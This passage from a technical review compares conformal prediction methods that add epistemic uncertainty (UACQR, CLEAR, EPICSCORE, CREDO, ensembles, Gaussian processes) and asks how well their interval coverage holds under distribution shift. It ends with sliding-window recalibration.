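The most direct way is to scale the interval, as the scaled dropout score does. The analyst divides each calibration error by $s(x)$, an estimate of the likely error size at that input, and the interval is $\hat f(x)\pm\hat q\,s(x)$. The estimate $s(x)$ has to account for both noise and model error, because both enter the score. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2(x)$ and the model error is $d(x)$, the typical (root-mean-square) error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+d(x)^2}$.

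In the two-region example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, the model error is 0 in the familiar region and 3 in the sparse one, and sparse inputs make up 5% of the calibration set but 60% of the inputs in use. The typical error is therefore 1 in the familiar region and $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$ in the sparse one. Suppose the analyst uses the correct scale of 1 for familiar inputs and some scale $s$ for sparse ones. The threshold $q$ then solves

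$$0.95\,\big[2\Phi(q)-1\big]+0.05\,\big[\Phi(sq-3)-\Phi(-sq-3)\big]=0.90.$$

| Scale in sparse region | Half-width, familiar region | Half-width, sparse region | Coverage, sparse region | Overall coverage after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.9 | 13% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 2.7 | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 3.4 | 66% | 76% |
| 3.16 | 1.62 | 5.1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.62 | 16.2 | 100% | 96% |

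With the correct scale, coverage after the shift is about 95%. It exceeds 90% because the sparse errors cluster around 3 instead of spreading around zero, so ±4.3 is enough to cover 90% of them. A scale of 1.5, about half the correct value, recovers only a third of the lost coverage. A scale three times too large makes the intervals much wider but doesn't reduce coverage.

A correct scale also helps when calibration can't because the calibration set contains no sparse points. The threshold is then 1.64, and coverage after the shift is again 95%, compared with 41% for constant-width intervals. But nobody knows the model error in advance, so coverage depends on how well $s(x)$ estimates it.

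### Uncertainty-aware CQR

Rossellini and colleagues object that CQR-r scales the adjustment by "the wrong type of uncertainty". Their method, uncertainty-aware CQR (UACQR), scales it by an estimate of the error in the two quantile curves.

The scaling version, UACQR-S, refits the quantile model on many bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the training set. At each input, the average of the refitted curves gives the band. Their standard deviations, $g_{\text{lo}}$ and $g_{\text{hi}}$, estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the interval is

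$$\big[\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x)-\hat t\,g_{\text{lo}}(x),\;\;\hat q_{\text{hi}}(x)+\hat t\,g_{\text{hi}}(x)\big].$$

The threshold $\hat t$ is the smallest number for which the intervals contain the required share of calibration outcomes. If the refitted upper curves have a standard deviation of 0.5 mmHg at age 50 and 4 mmHg at age 85, a threshold of 1.5 raises the upper end of the interval by 0.75 mmHg at age 50 and 6 mmHg at age 85.

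The percentile version, UACQR-P, uses no standard deviation. It sorts the $B$ refitted estimates of each quantile and returns

$$\big[\hat q_{\text{lo}}^{(B+1-\hat t)}(x),\;\;\hat q_{\text{hi}}^{(\hat t)}(x)\big],$$

where the number in brackets is the rank of the estimate. With 100 refits and $\hat t=80$, the interval runs from the 21st smallest estimate of the lower quantile to the 80th smallest estimate of the upper one. These lie close to the middle estimates where the refits agree and further out where they disagree. If even the most extreme estimates contain too few calibration outcomes, the interval is infinite at every input.

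Refitting a model 100 times takes a lot of computation, so Rossellini and colleagues also propose shortcuts. Each tree in a random forest is already fitted to its own bootstrap sample, so the trees' quantile estimates can serve as the ensemble. For a neural network, they measure how much the predictions change between epochs (passes through the training data), because networks tend to fit easy regions early and difficult ones late.

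Rossellini and colleagues simulated 150 datasets of 100 points each. The input $x$ lay between 0 and 1, the mean outcome was $\sin(x^{-3})$, which oscillates faster as $x$ approaches zero, and the noise had a standard deviation of $x^2$. The noise was therefore small near zero, but the model error was large. They used a neural network with settings that encouraged overfitting, and estimated epistemic uncertainty from 999 epochs.

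CQR, CQR-r and both versions of UACQR reached 90% marginal coverage. For inputs near zero, the coverage of CQR and CQR-r fell far below 90%, offset by excess coverage elsewhere. Both versions of UACQR stayed close to 90% across the range. Data were only moderately scarce near zero, with about 12% of the inputs below 0.2. The network probably failed there mainly because the curve oscillates too fast to learn from so few points, so the simulation tests sensitivity to difficult regions as much as to sparse ones.

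Rossellini and colleagues tested the methods with quantile regression forests on nine real datasets, using 20 random splits of each. UACQR-P had a lower average Winkler score than CQR on seven datasets, by 1% to 9%. UACQR-S stayed within about 2% of CQR on all nine. They explain that quantile models often cover close to 90% of outcomes before calibration, which leaves $\hat t$ near zero, so the interval is nearly the same whatever $\hat t$ multiplies.

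UACQR-P's advantage over CQR also depends on the type of ensemble. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* tested both methods with gradient-boosted trees on 13 datasets, and UACQR-P had a higher (worse) average Winkler score on all of them. On bike-sharing data, UACQR-P scored 9% better than CQR with forests but 17% worse with boosted trees.

### When calibration switches the epistemic term off

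The small thresholds are a more serious problem under shift. In the two-region example, suppose the band extends 1.64 either side of its centre, as the noise requires, and the refitted curves have a standard deviation of 0 in the familiar region and 3 in the sparse one. Calibration then gives $\hat t=0.88$, and the intervals cover 90% in both regions, so the shift does not reduce coverage.

If the quantile model overestimates the noise by 14%, the band extends 1.88 everywhere. This band already covers 90% of the calibration set because sparse points are rare. The threshold $\hat t$ is therefore zero, and UACQR-S returns the band unchanged. Coverage after the shift is 46%, even though the epistemic estimate is perfect. If the band were wider, $\hat t$ would be negative, and the intervals would shrink most where the refitted models disagree most.

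Small errors in the epistemic estimate matter too. If the noise estimate is correct but the epistemic standard deviation in the familiar region is 0.1 instead of 0, $\hat t$ falls to 0.60 and coverage after the shift is 77%. Familiar points outnumber sparse ones 19 to 1, so even slightly wider intervals at familiar points lower the threshold, which narrows the intervals at sparse points.

The spread among bootstrap refits also doesn't reflect errors that all the refits share, so Rossellini and colleagues recommend their method for flexible models with high variance and low bias.

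### Separate weights for noise and model uncertainty

CLEAR avoids the fixed noise estimate. Azizi and colleagues give the noise and the epistemic uncertainty separate weights:

$$\hat f(x)\pm\big[\gamma_1\,a(x)+\gamma_2\,e(x)\big],\qquad \lambda=\gamma_2/\gamma_1.$$

Here $a(x)$ is an aleatoric width and $e(x)$ is an epistemic width. In practice, each can differ between the upper and lower sides. UACQR-S resembles the special case $\gamma_1=1$. In the example with the 14% overestimate, setting $\gamma_1=0.875$ and $\gamma_2=0.88$ restores the correct intervals, with 90% coverage in both regions.

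The epistemic width $e(x)$ comes from a procedure in *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) that builds on the predictability-computability-stability framework for data analysis. The procedure trains several types of model, discards those that predict poorly, and refits the rest on bootstrap samples. The width is the distance from the median prediction to an outer quantile of the predictions.

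PCS-UQ on its own multiplies this distance by a constant until the intervals cover enough outcomes. On 17 datasets, its intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those of three conformal methods, none of which was CQR. But the predictions' spread does not include noise, so the constant must be large enough to cover it. If the spread in the two-region example were 0.1 in the familiar region and 3 in the sparse one, the constant would be about 16, and intervals in the sparse region would extend 49 on either side.

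Azizi and colleagues estimate the aleatoric width by fitting quantile regression to the residuals $Y-\hat f(X)$ instead of the outcomes. A quantile model that is too simple can badly distort the width if it is fit to the outcomes, but fitting it to the residuals is at worst roughly equivalent to assuming constant noise.

The ratio $\lambda$ comes from a search over about 4,000 values between 0 and 100. For each value, ordinary conformal calibration gives the smallest $\gamma_1$ whose intervals cover enough held-out outcomes. The search keeps the $\lambda$ with the lowest average pinball loss, which ranks intervals in the same order as the Winkler score. With unlimited calibration data, this method cannot do worse than fixing either $\lambda$ or $\gamma_1$ in advance, provided the search includes the corresponding ratio.

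Sparse regions contain few calibration points. The calibration sets in this study had at least 150 points. In a set of 150, a region with 5% of the points would contribute seven or eight to the choice of ratio. Azizi and colleagues warn that the two weights could overfit smaller sets.

### How much did the epistemic width contribute?

Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 datasets with ten random splits each and a 95% coverage target. After all methods had been adjusted to the same test coverage, CQR's intervals were 28.3% wider than CLEAR's and the calibrated ensemble's were 17.5% wider. They summarise these figures as CLEAR's gains in interval width. CLEAR's intervals were therefore roughly 22% narrower than CQR's and 15% narrower than the ensemble's.

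Another baseline used the same residual-based quantile model as CLEAR but left out the epistemic term. Its intervals were only 3% wider than CLEAR's, so most of CLEAR's improvement in width over CQR came from how it estimates noise. The baseline's pinball loss was 9.4% higher, which suggests that the epistemic term mainly made intervals wider where they needed to be and narrower elsewhere.

The gains also held with other models. When a deep ensemble estimated the epistemic width and a neural network that predicts several quantiles at once estimated the aleatoric width, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6% narrower than the ensemble's and 13.4% narrower than the quantile network's.

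CLEAR also did better than both versions of UACQR on 14 of the 17 datasets. On three of them its intervals were often 40% to 70% narrower, but they were wider on medical insurance costs. UACQR-P returned infinite intervals in one of ten runs on a dataset about buildings' energy efficiency. Azizi and colleagues attribute part of CLEAR's advantage to the residual-based noise estimate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second weight either.

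The simulations test coverage in sparse regions more directly. Azizi and colleagues drew 5,000 inputs from a standard normal distribution, used 70% of them for training, and measured coverage at increasing distances from the centre. Only about nine training points in each dataset would lie more than three standard deviations out. Averaged over 100 datasets, the residual-based quantile model covered enough outcomes near the centre but too few far from it. The calibrated ensemble covered slightly too few near the centre, and its intervals became too wide further out. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every distance. The results were similar when the noise varied with the input and when there were up to 20 input variables.

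This result is good evidence that the combination can work, at least for smooth functions. The ensemble's predictions spread apart where its errors grew, which is not guaranteed. The calibration data also came from the same normal distribution and included some distant points, which partly informed the search for $\lambda$.

The ratio varied widely in a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa. With two predictors, the search gave $\lambda=0.64$, and the epistemic part of the interval was 3% as large as the aleatoric part. With all predictors and a fifth of the training data, $\lambda$ reached 100, the upper limit of the search, and the epistemic part was about 250 times as large as the aleatoric part. House prices probably have more noise than this ratio suggests. As Azizi and colleagues point out, $\lambda$ also corrects for the scales of the two estimates, so it doesn't measure the uncertainties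 themselves.

### A model of the errors

UACQR and CLEAR estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models, so they can miss errors that all the models share. EPICSCORE, introduced in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, uses the fitted model's errors on held-out data, which it divides into two parts.

1. On the first part, compute an ordinary score $s(x,y)$, such as the absolute error, for each point. Fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the score from the input.
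2. Average the model's predicted distributions over the posterior for its parameters $\theta$. With $D$ for the scores and inputs in the first part, this gives
$$F(s\mid x,D)=\int F(s\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$
3. On the second part, compute the new score $s'(x,y)=F\big(s(x,y)\mid x,D\big)$ and take its usual conformal quantile as the threshold $\hat t$.

The new score states where an error ranks among the errors that the Bayesian model expects at that input. A miss of 6 mmHg might rank at 0.95 for a patient whose outcome should be easy to predict, but at 0.60 for an unusual one. For the absolute error, the resulting interval is

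$$\hat f(x)\pm F^{-1}(\hat t\mid x,D).$$

When there are few scores near $x$, the posterior leaves many score distributions plausible, and their average is more spread out, which usually widens the interval. If the predicted score is normal with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the half-width is $\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat t)$. With $\hat t=0.9$, a patient whose predicted score has a mean of 4 mmHg and a standard deviation of 3 mmHg gets an interval of plus or minus 7.8 mmHg, while a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7 give plus or minus 14. Because the score is an absolute error and has no sign, its mean can only affect the width, although the paper prints $\mu(x)$ as a shift of the interval's centre.

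EPICSCORE can also start from the CQR score, and the adjustment to the quantile band then varies with the input. For the Bayesian model, the paper uses a Gaussian process, a sum of regression trees, or a network with MC dropout that predicts a mixture of normal distributions.

In the two-region example, a Bayesian model with enough data would learn that scores are larger in the sparse region. The intervals would be ±1.64 in the familiar region and ±4.28 in the sparse one, with 90% coverage in both, even if every member of an ensemble had made the same wrong prediction. But the held-out data must include sparse points. Scores in the familiar region follow the same distribution at every input, so a Gaussian process tuned only to those scores would be unlikely to predict larger errors elsewhere.

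For independent and identically distributed data, the method guarantees the usual marginal coverage, whichever Bayesian model the user picks. If the predicted distribution of the score also converges to the true one at all inputs, conditional coverage is guaranteed to approach the target as the calibration set grows. This convergence is hard to achieve with an approximation such as dropout.

In a simulated example from the paper, 85% of the data fall in two outer regions with little noise and the rest in a noisy middle region, leaving almost no data at the boundaries. Methods that scale the interval by an estimate of the noise produced narrow intervals at the boundaries, because the sparse data led to low estimates of the spread. EPICSCORE with regression trees widened its intervals there. This is only one simulated dataset, and the example includes no coverage figures for the boundaries.

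On 13 real datasets, with 50 random splits each, the dropout version had a lower average Winkler score than CQR on 11. The improvement ranged from almost nothing on red wine ratings to 24% on wave energy data. With a neural network and the absolute error as the starting score, the dropout version was among the best methods on 12 datasets. A model of the score captures changes in noise as well as in model error, so part of these gains may be unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

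The paper also tested image classification with 100 classes and an 80% coverage target. It grouped the prediction sets by size and measured the coverage of each group. The lowest group coverage was 73% for EPICSCORE and 55% for a standard conformal method, so EPICSCORE's larger sets matched the difficulty of the images better.

### An envelope over plausible quantiles

UACQR and CLEAR set the weight of the epistemic term during calibration. *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) fixes that weight before calibration. It fits a Bayesian neural network for quantiles and draws many parameter settings from the posterior. Each draw gives a plausible lower and upper quantile at input $x$.

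For a trimming level $\gamma$, CREDO discards the lowest $\gamma/2$ of the lower quantiles and the highest $\gamma/2$ of the upper ones. The most extreme remaining values, $\ell(x)$ and $u(x)$, form an envelope around the plausible bands. Calibration then adds one constant, as in CQR:

$$\big[\ell(x)-\hat\tau,\;\;u(x)+\hat\tau\big].$$

The final width is the sum of the average width of the individual bands, the extra width of the envelope, and $2\hat\tau$ from calibration. If the bands for a patient average 20 mmHg, the envelope is 26 mmHg wide and $\hat\tau$ is −1, the final width is 20 + 6 − 2 = 24 mmHg. A doctor could see that disagreement between plausible models added 6 mmHg.

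In the two-region example, suppose CREDO's envelope extends the correct band by 0.1 on each side in the familiar region and by 3 in the sparse one. Calibration subtracts about 0.11 everywhere, and coverage after the shift is 92%. UACQR-S covered 77% with standard deviations of the same size, because its calibration shrank the adjustment in the sparse region from 3 to 1.8. If these extensions and standard deviations were half as large, CREDO's coverage would fall to 71%, while UACQR-S would double its threshold and stay at 77%. So the envelope works better than scaling when the posterior has the right scale, but worse when only the ratio between inputs is right.

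Bayesian models can be overconfident far from the data, so Cabezas and colleagues also offer an adaptive version that trims less when $x$ is far from its $k$-th nearest training point. This distance directly measures how sparse the training data are near $x$, a measure that bootstrap refits do not use. However, the envelope cannot extend beyond the posterior draws, so it stays narrow if they all cluster around the same wrong value.

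If the Bayesian model is correct, the envelope contains a new outcome with posterior probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha_0)$, where $1-\alpha_0$ is the nominal coverage of each band. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha_0$ are both 10%, this lower bound is 81%. The conformal step provides the usual 90% marginal coverage without assuming that the model is correct.

Cabezas and colleagues compared CREDO with the other methods on 12 datasets, using 30 random splits. They projected the test inputs onto two dimensions and flagged the 5% that looked most isolated as outliers. Their results, averaged over the datasets, are below.

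| Method | Coverage on outliers | Width on outliers relative to typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CQR | 86% | 1.02 |
| CQR-r | 86% | 1.01 |
| EPICSCORE | 87% | 1.07 |
| UACQR-S | 88% | 1.06 |
| UACQR-P | 88% | 1.08 |
| CREDO | 90% | 1.15 |
| CREDO, adaptive | 90% | 1.15 |

CREDO did best, and its advantage was largest on small datasets. On 2,161 school records, it covered 88% of outliers, while CQR covered 79%. On the largest dataset, with 54,000 records of wave energy converters, every method covered between 84% and 86%. CQR lost only four percentage points of coverage on average, so these outliers were much milder than the sparse region in the example. The projection also distorts distances, so some of the flagged points may not have been isolated in the original data.

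The comparison does not isolate the effect of the envelope, because CREDO used a Bayesian neural network and all the other methods used boosted trees. The adaptive version's average Winkler score was 15% worse than CQR's on power-plant data and 32% better on wave energy data. How well each type of model fits the data could account for much of these gaps.

### Exchangeability and random splits

The finite-sample guarantees for these methods all come from the rank argument. UACQR and CREDO estimate epistemic uncertainty from the training set, and EPICSCORE estimates it from a reserved part of the held-out data. In all three, the score is fixed before calibration begins, as the argument requires. CLEAR's default version lacks this guarantee even for exchangeable data, because it chooses both weights on the same data. A variant that chooses $\lambda$ on one part of the held-out data and $\gamma_1$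 on another has the guarantee, as does a modified version of PCS-UQ.

None of these theorems covers shifted inputs. Azizi and colleagues state that CLEAR has no formal guarantee under extreme shifts, and *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* leaves distribution shift to future work. Azizi and colleagues conjecture that, in almost any realistic problem and for any sample size, CQR's coverage far enough from the data stays below the target by some fixed amount. Their simulations agree with this conjecture.

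Most of the experiments split a single dataset at random, but the house-price study split the sales by date. Random splits make the data exchangeable, so CQR also reaches its target coverage on average, and the methods can differ only in how they distribute width and coverage between inputs.

Random splits can understate the value of a good epistemic estimate. In the two-region example, replacing constant-width intervals with the correct width in each region improves the average Winkler score from 5.4 to 4.4 on a random split, and from 18.2 to 7.4 after the shift. Random splits can also hide a bad estimate, because intervals that are too narrow at rare inputs hardly affect the average until those inputs become common.

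## Do intervals with an epistemic component keep their coverage under shift?

Intervals with an epistemic component usually keep more of their coverage under shift than quantile-based intervals do, but no method that always returns a finite interval has been reliable outside the training range. The broadest evidence comes from Lawal and colleagues, who tested quantile models, dropout, an ensemble and Gaussian processes under the same three levels of shift.

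### Seven datasets, three levels of shift

Each dataset has a variable whose values might fall outside the model's data when an engineer uses the model. The variable is the specimen's age for concrete strength, the glazed area for a building's heating load, the air temperature for a power plant's output, and the speed for two datasets on vessels. The sixth dataset covers the remaining life of turbofan engines, some of which develop a second type of fault. The seventh comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street, and its variable is calendar time.

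With no shift, training and test records come from a random split of one population. In the soft shift, each record enters the training population with probability

$$\pi=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}},$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which its variable exceeds the average. An average record has a 50% chance, and a record one standard deviation higher has an 18% chance. The remaining records form the test population, so both populations span the whole range but the test records lie mostly at the high end.

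In the hard shift, a cut-off separates the training data from the test data. The concrete models train on specimens up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older ones. The power-plant models train on the coolest three quarters of hours and make predictions for the hottest quarter. The engine models train without the second fault type, and the sensor models train on data from before December and make predictions for the winter.

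Lawal and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage, tuned every method only on the training population, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Of their 12 methods, 11 always return a finite interval, while the other, a weighted form of CQR, can abstain.

Five of the 11 have an epistemic component: MC dropout, a deep ensemble of five networks, a Bayesian neural network, a Gaussian process and a conformal Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that narrows near the training data and returns to its original spread far from them. The conformal version divides each calibration error by the predictive standard deviation, which combines noise with uncertainty about the function. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) also normalises the score by the predictive variance.

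The table gives coverage in percent, averaged over the seven datasets, and width as a share of the outcome's full range. NGBoost is a boosted-tree method that predicts a mean and a noise level, and the quantile network is a neural network trained on the pinball loss. Neither has an epistemic component or a conformal step.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
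|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 96 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 0.31 |
| MC dropout | 96 | 93 | 85 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 81 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 79 | 70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 90 | 75 | 0.67 |
| NGBoost | 88 | 81 | 72 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile network | 90 | 85 | 77 | 46 | 0.27 |

Under soft shift, the conformal Gaussian process stayed within a percentage point of the target coverage on average and covered 90% in its worst subgroup, seven points more than CQR did in its own. Only NGBoost, constant-width conformal intervals and CQR lost coverage consistently enough for the drop to remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, and none of them has an epistemic component. The deep ensemble does have one, but its average coverage was the same as CQR's and its coverage in the worst subgroup was slightly lower.

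The Gaussian process without a conformal step covered only 87%. This suggests that calibration and an epistemic component complement each other, though the two versions also train on different amounts of data.

Under hard shift, every method's coverage was far below 95%. Coverage dropped more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 77 combinations of method and dataset.

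### Tree models freeze

The heating-load data show how a tree-based interval fails. The models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and predicted for buildings with 40%. At 40% glazing, CQR and a quantile forest predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the same as they had learned for 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. CQR covered 4% of the outcomes. The constant that CQR adds to its band could not correct this error, because it was calibrated on buildings where the band was in the right place.

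On the yacht data, resistance rises steeply above the training speeds, and every tree-based method covered 0% of outcomes.

Refitting the trees on bootstrap samples, as UACQR does, would not solve this, because each refitted tree also gives a constant prediction beyond its last split. The spread of predictions across refits therefore stops growing there too.

### Gaussian processes widen by an amount the kernel sets

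A Gaussian process does widen beyond the data. How quickly depends on its kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, has a length-scale $\ell$ and a prior standard deviation $s$. After one noise-free observation, the standard deviation of the function at distance $d$ is

$$s\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}.$$

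Suppose the oldest patient in the blood-pressure trial was 70, the new patient is 85, and $s$ is 10 mmHg. Using only the observation at 70, the standard deviation at 85 is 8 mmHg with a length-scale of 15 years and 2.5 mmHg with a length-scale of 60 years. The data constrain the length-scale only through how the outcome varies between ages 40 and 70, so the width at 85 can be badly wrong if the outcome behaves differently after 70.

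The choice of kernel can change coverage substantially. On the naval data, which concern wear in a ship's gas turbine, the plain Gaussian process with the default RBF kernel covered every outcome under hard shift, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's full range. When tuning replaced that kernel with one from the Matérn family, which assumes rougher functions, coverage fell to 80%, and the conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54%. On the heating-load data, tuning the kernel raised the conformal version's coverage from 25% to 72%.

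The width is also bounded, since the standard deviation in the formula never exceeds $s$. This may be one reason the conformal Gaussian process covered only 32% of outcomes on the yacht data, where the typical method's error grew 70-fold.

### Ensembles rank errors well but widen too little

Under hard shift, the rank correlation between the deep ensemble's interval widths and its absolute errors had a median of 0.65 across the datasets, so its intervals tended to be widest where its errors were largest. The median was 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for constant-width intervals.

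The ensemble still covered only 60% of outcomes because its intervals did not widen enough. In the heating-load example, it followed the trend better than the trees did, predicting 24.5 kWh/m² when the observed value was 25.4.

Lawal and colleagues note that multiplying the ensemble's interval widths by a constant could restore coverage without changing the ranking, if the constant were estimated from errors in the new population. They did not test a constant estimated from the old population.

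### Extrapolation and conditional shift

The averages for hard shift combine two kinds of shift. On the five datasets where the models had to extrapolate, the 11 methods covered 46% of outcomes on average, with results from 0% to 100%. On the engine and sensor data, where the training and test inputs overlap but the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, they covered 81%.

These two shifts were comparatively mild, so this result does not mean that conditional shift is harmless in general. The typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold on the engines and 2-fold on the sensor, compared with 14-fold on the naval data.

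The ranking of methods also reverses on the sensor data, where the two Gaussian process methods did worst, covering 71% to 72%. At most 1.6% of the winter records lay outside the training range on any one input, so most inputs looked similar to the training data. Month by month from December to March, CQR covered between 86% and 93%, the deep ensemble 77% to 84%, and the plain Gaussian process 69% to 74%.

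The Gaussian processes' interval widths depend only on the inputs, so it is unsurprising that these models had no advantage here. It is less clear why they did worse than CQR. They assume the same noise level at every input, which may have made their intervals too narrow where the sensor was noisiest.

### Choices made on familiar data

The kernel results are part of a wider pattern. Lawal and colleagues compared each tuned method's improvement in Winkler score on validation data with its improvement on test data. The rank correlation was 0.33 without shift and 0.40 under soft shift, but 0.04 under hard shift. In the hard-shift tests, the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases.

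Coverage under hard shift ranged from 37% to 73% with the default settings and from 40% to 75% with the tuned ones, so tuning did not cause the collapse either. Validation data from the old population contain little information about how a kernel or network will extrapolate. The same concern applies to CLEAR, which chooses its ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width using data from before the shift.

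A poorly chosen calibration set can also reduce coverage, even when the epistemic estimate is good. The engine data contain many records per engine, and Lawal and colleagues drew calibration records at random in one test, so most came from engines already in the training set. Errors on those engines were smaller than errors on new ones. Even without a shift, the conformal Gaussian process's coverage fell from 96% to 91%, and coverage in its worst subgroup fell from 91% to 80%. CQR's coverage fell by only two percentage points on average.

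### The component or the model family?

Under hard shift, the five methods with an epistemic component averaged 65% coverage and the six without one averaged 49%. The first group also started higher, at 95% compared with 91%, so coverage fell by about 31 points in the first group and 42 in the second.

That difference supports the thesis, but five of the six methods without an epistemic component use trees, which have their own problem with extrapolation. The neural networks are a fairer comparison because they all have two hidden ReLU layers. From no shift to hard shift, the quantile network lost 44 points of coverage, the Bayesian network 42, the deep ensemble 36 and MC dropout 31. Under hard shift, the ensemble's prediction error was close to the quantile network's (0.36 and 0.39 of the outcome's range), but its intervals were about 50% wider. So an epistemic component probably helps,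 by 2 to 13 points in these networks, though the quantile network also models noise differently, which could account for some of the gap.

Under hard shift, MC dropout covered nine percentage points more than CQR with intervals of the same average width. The conformal Gaussian process covered 19 points more than CQR, but its intervals were more than twice as wide.

No method was clearly best on the Winkler score. Among the 11 methods, CQR and the conformal Gaussian process had the same average rank under hard shift, 5.0. The quantile forest, which has no epistemic component, had the best average rank, 4.4. A test for differences in rank gave $p=0.63$, but with only seven datasets the test has little power and could have missed real differences in interval quality.

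The dropout and ensemble intervals had no conformal step, but this probably made little difference to the comparison. Without a shift, both methods covered 96% of outcomes against a target of 95%, so calibrating them on the pre-shift population would have left most of their intervals about as wide as before.

### Ensembles with recalibration

Gustafsson and colleagues did calibrate their ensembles, using the same additive constant as CQR. Besides the eight image datasets discussed earlier, they built two more that allow a direct comparison between gaps and extrapolation. The training images in one pair of datasets leave out the middle of the range of cell counts or chair angles, while those in the other pair leave out both ends.

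If coverage was 90% on outcomes within the training range, the overall figures imply the following coverage on the missing outcomes.

| Outcomes missing from training | CQR | Plain ensemble | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell counts | 39% | 45% | 51% |
| Middle chair angles | 29% | 45% | 39% |
| Lowest and highest cell counts | 14% | 10% | 27% |
| Lowest and highest chair angles | 18% | 4% | 5% |

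Both ensembles did better than CQR in the gaps. At the ends, only the Gaussian ensemble did better than CQR, and only for cell counts. On chair angles outside the training range, the intervals from both ensembles missed nearly all the true values. The first row is the least certain, because CQR's overall coverage there had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across runs. Over all ten shifted datasets, the Gaussian ensemble averaged 74% coverage and CQR 71%.

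Adding a constant to every interval dilutes an ensemble's signal, so rescaling might work better. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tests a flexible form of rescaling on ensembles that model systems of atoms. It fits a non-decreasing curve from predicted variance to squared error on familiar validation data, then applies the curve to shifted data. This worked well for unfamiliar systems. In models trained only on high-fidelity data, the calibration error of the epistemic estimate fell from 2.02 to 0.44, where zero means predicted and actual error sizes match.

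The correction transferred poorly to structures with unusually high energies. The errors there were larger than any in the validation set, and the fitted curve is flat beyond the validation range. These results suggest an answer to the question Lawal and colleagues left open: a rescaling learned on familiar data can work under some shifts, but extrapolation can produce errors too large for it to capture.

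Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, applied conformal recalibration to three uncertainty estimates for models of atomic forces and energies, including a shallow ensemble, which puts several output layers on one shared network. They measured the average gap between nominal and actual coverage across all coverage levels. On familiar materials, the ensemble's gap was as low as half a percentage point. On molecules attached to surfaces, a task absent from the training data, the gap grew for every method and exceeded 35 percentage points for some.

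As in the engineering benchmark, the ranking of errors held up better than the calibration, but not on every test set. With the smaller training set and the simpler underlying model, the ensemble's uncertainty was negatively correlated with the error on four of seven test sets. With a richer model and more data, the correlation was negative on one.

Results are similar for classifying satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that an ensemble reduced one model's calibration error under moderate cloud but increased it under the heaviest cloud. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but had about three times the calibration error on clear images.

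Disagreement between models may also reflect mixed outcomes among similar training examples rather than unfamiliarity. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested an ensemble of three boosted-tree models that predict whether a molecule crosses from the blood into the brain. The test molecules had core structures (scaffolds) that did not occur in the training data. An uncertainty score almost identical to the ensemble's variance had a rank correlation of 0.53 with how mixed the outcomes were among similar training molecules. Its correlation with the molecule's novelty was 0.16, which fell to 0.05 after controlling for mixed outcomes. Mixed outcomes also predicted errors better than novelty did on this task, so the ensemble's uncertainty ranking was still useful.

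Their second task was to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, using CQR with a 90% target. On new scaffolds, CQR covered 84.1% of outcomes when the calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training set. When the calibration molecules also had new scaffolds, the same quantile model covered 90.4% of the same test molecules, with intervals about 15% wider. CQR therefore reached its target on average without an epistemic component once it was calibrated on outcomes from the new population.

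The source of the calibration data could also explain why Badkul and Xie found 91% coverage on unfamiliar scaffolds even with constant-width intervals. They attribute this coverage to the design of conformal prediction, which ensures it only if the calibration and test molecules are exchangeable. On average, their two adaptive methods produced intervals 2% and 20% wider than the constant-width ones.

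## What does recalibrating on a moving window repair?

Recalibrating on a moving window restores average coverage after a delay, as long as true outcomes keep arriving. It does not concentrate the extra width on the inputs that need it, and it does not change the model.

### The procedure and its delay

Sliding-window recalibration treats the calibration set as a queue. Schweizer and colleagues start the queue with the ordinary calibration scores, then repeat four steps for each new point.

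1. Give an interval using the current threshold, and wait for the true outcome.
2. Compute the outcome's score and add it to the window.
3. Drop the oldest score, so that the window keeps its length.
4. Recompute the threshold before the next prediction.

Suppose the window holds 500 scores and the target coverage is 90%, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If an abrupt shift makes every new score larger than all the old ones, the threshold remains an old score until 50 new scores have entered the window and only 450 old ones remain. The intervals therefore miss at least the first 50 outcomes after the shift.

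Coverage then recovers slowly. When the window contains $k \ge 50$ new scores, the threshold is the $(k-49)$-th smallest of them. If the new scores are exchangeable with one another, the interval covers the next outcome with probability $(k-49)/(k+1)$.

| New scores in the window | Chance of covering the next outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 0% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 50% |
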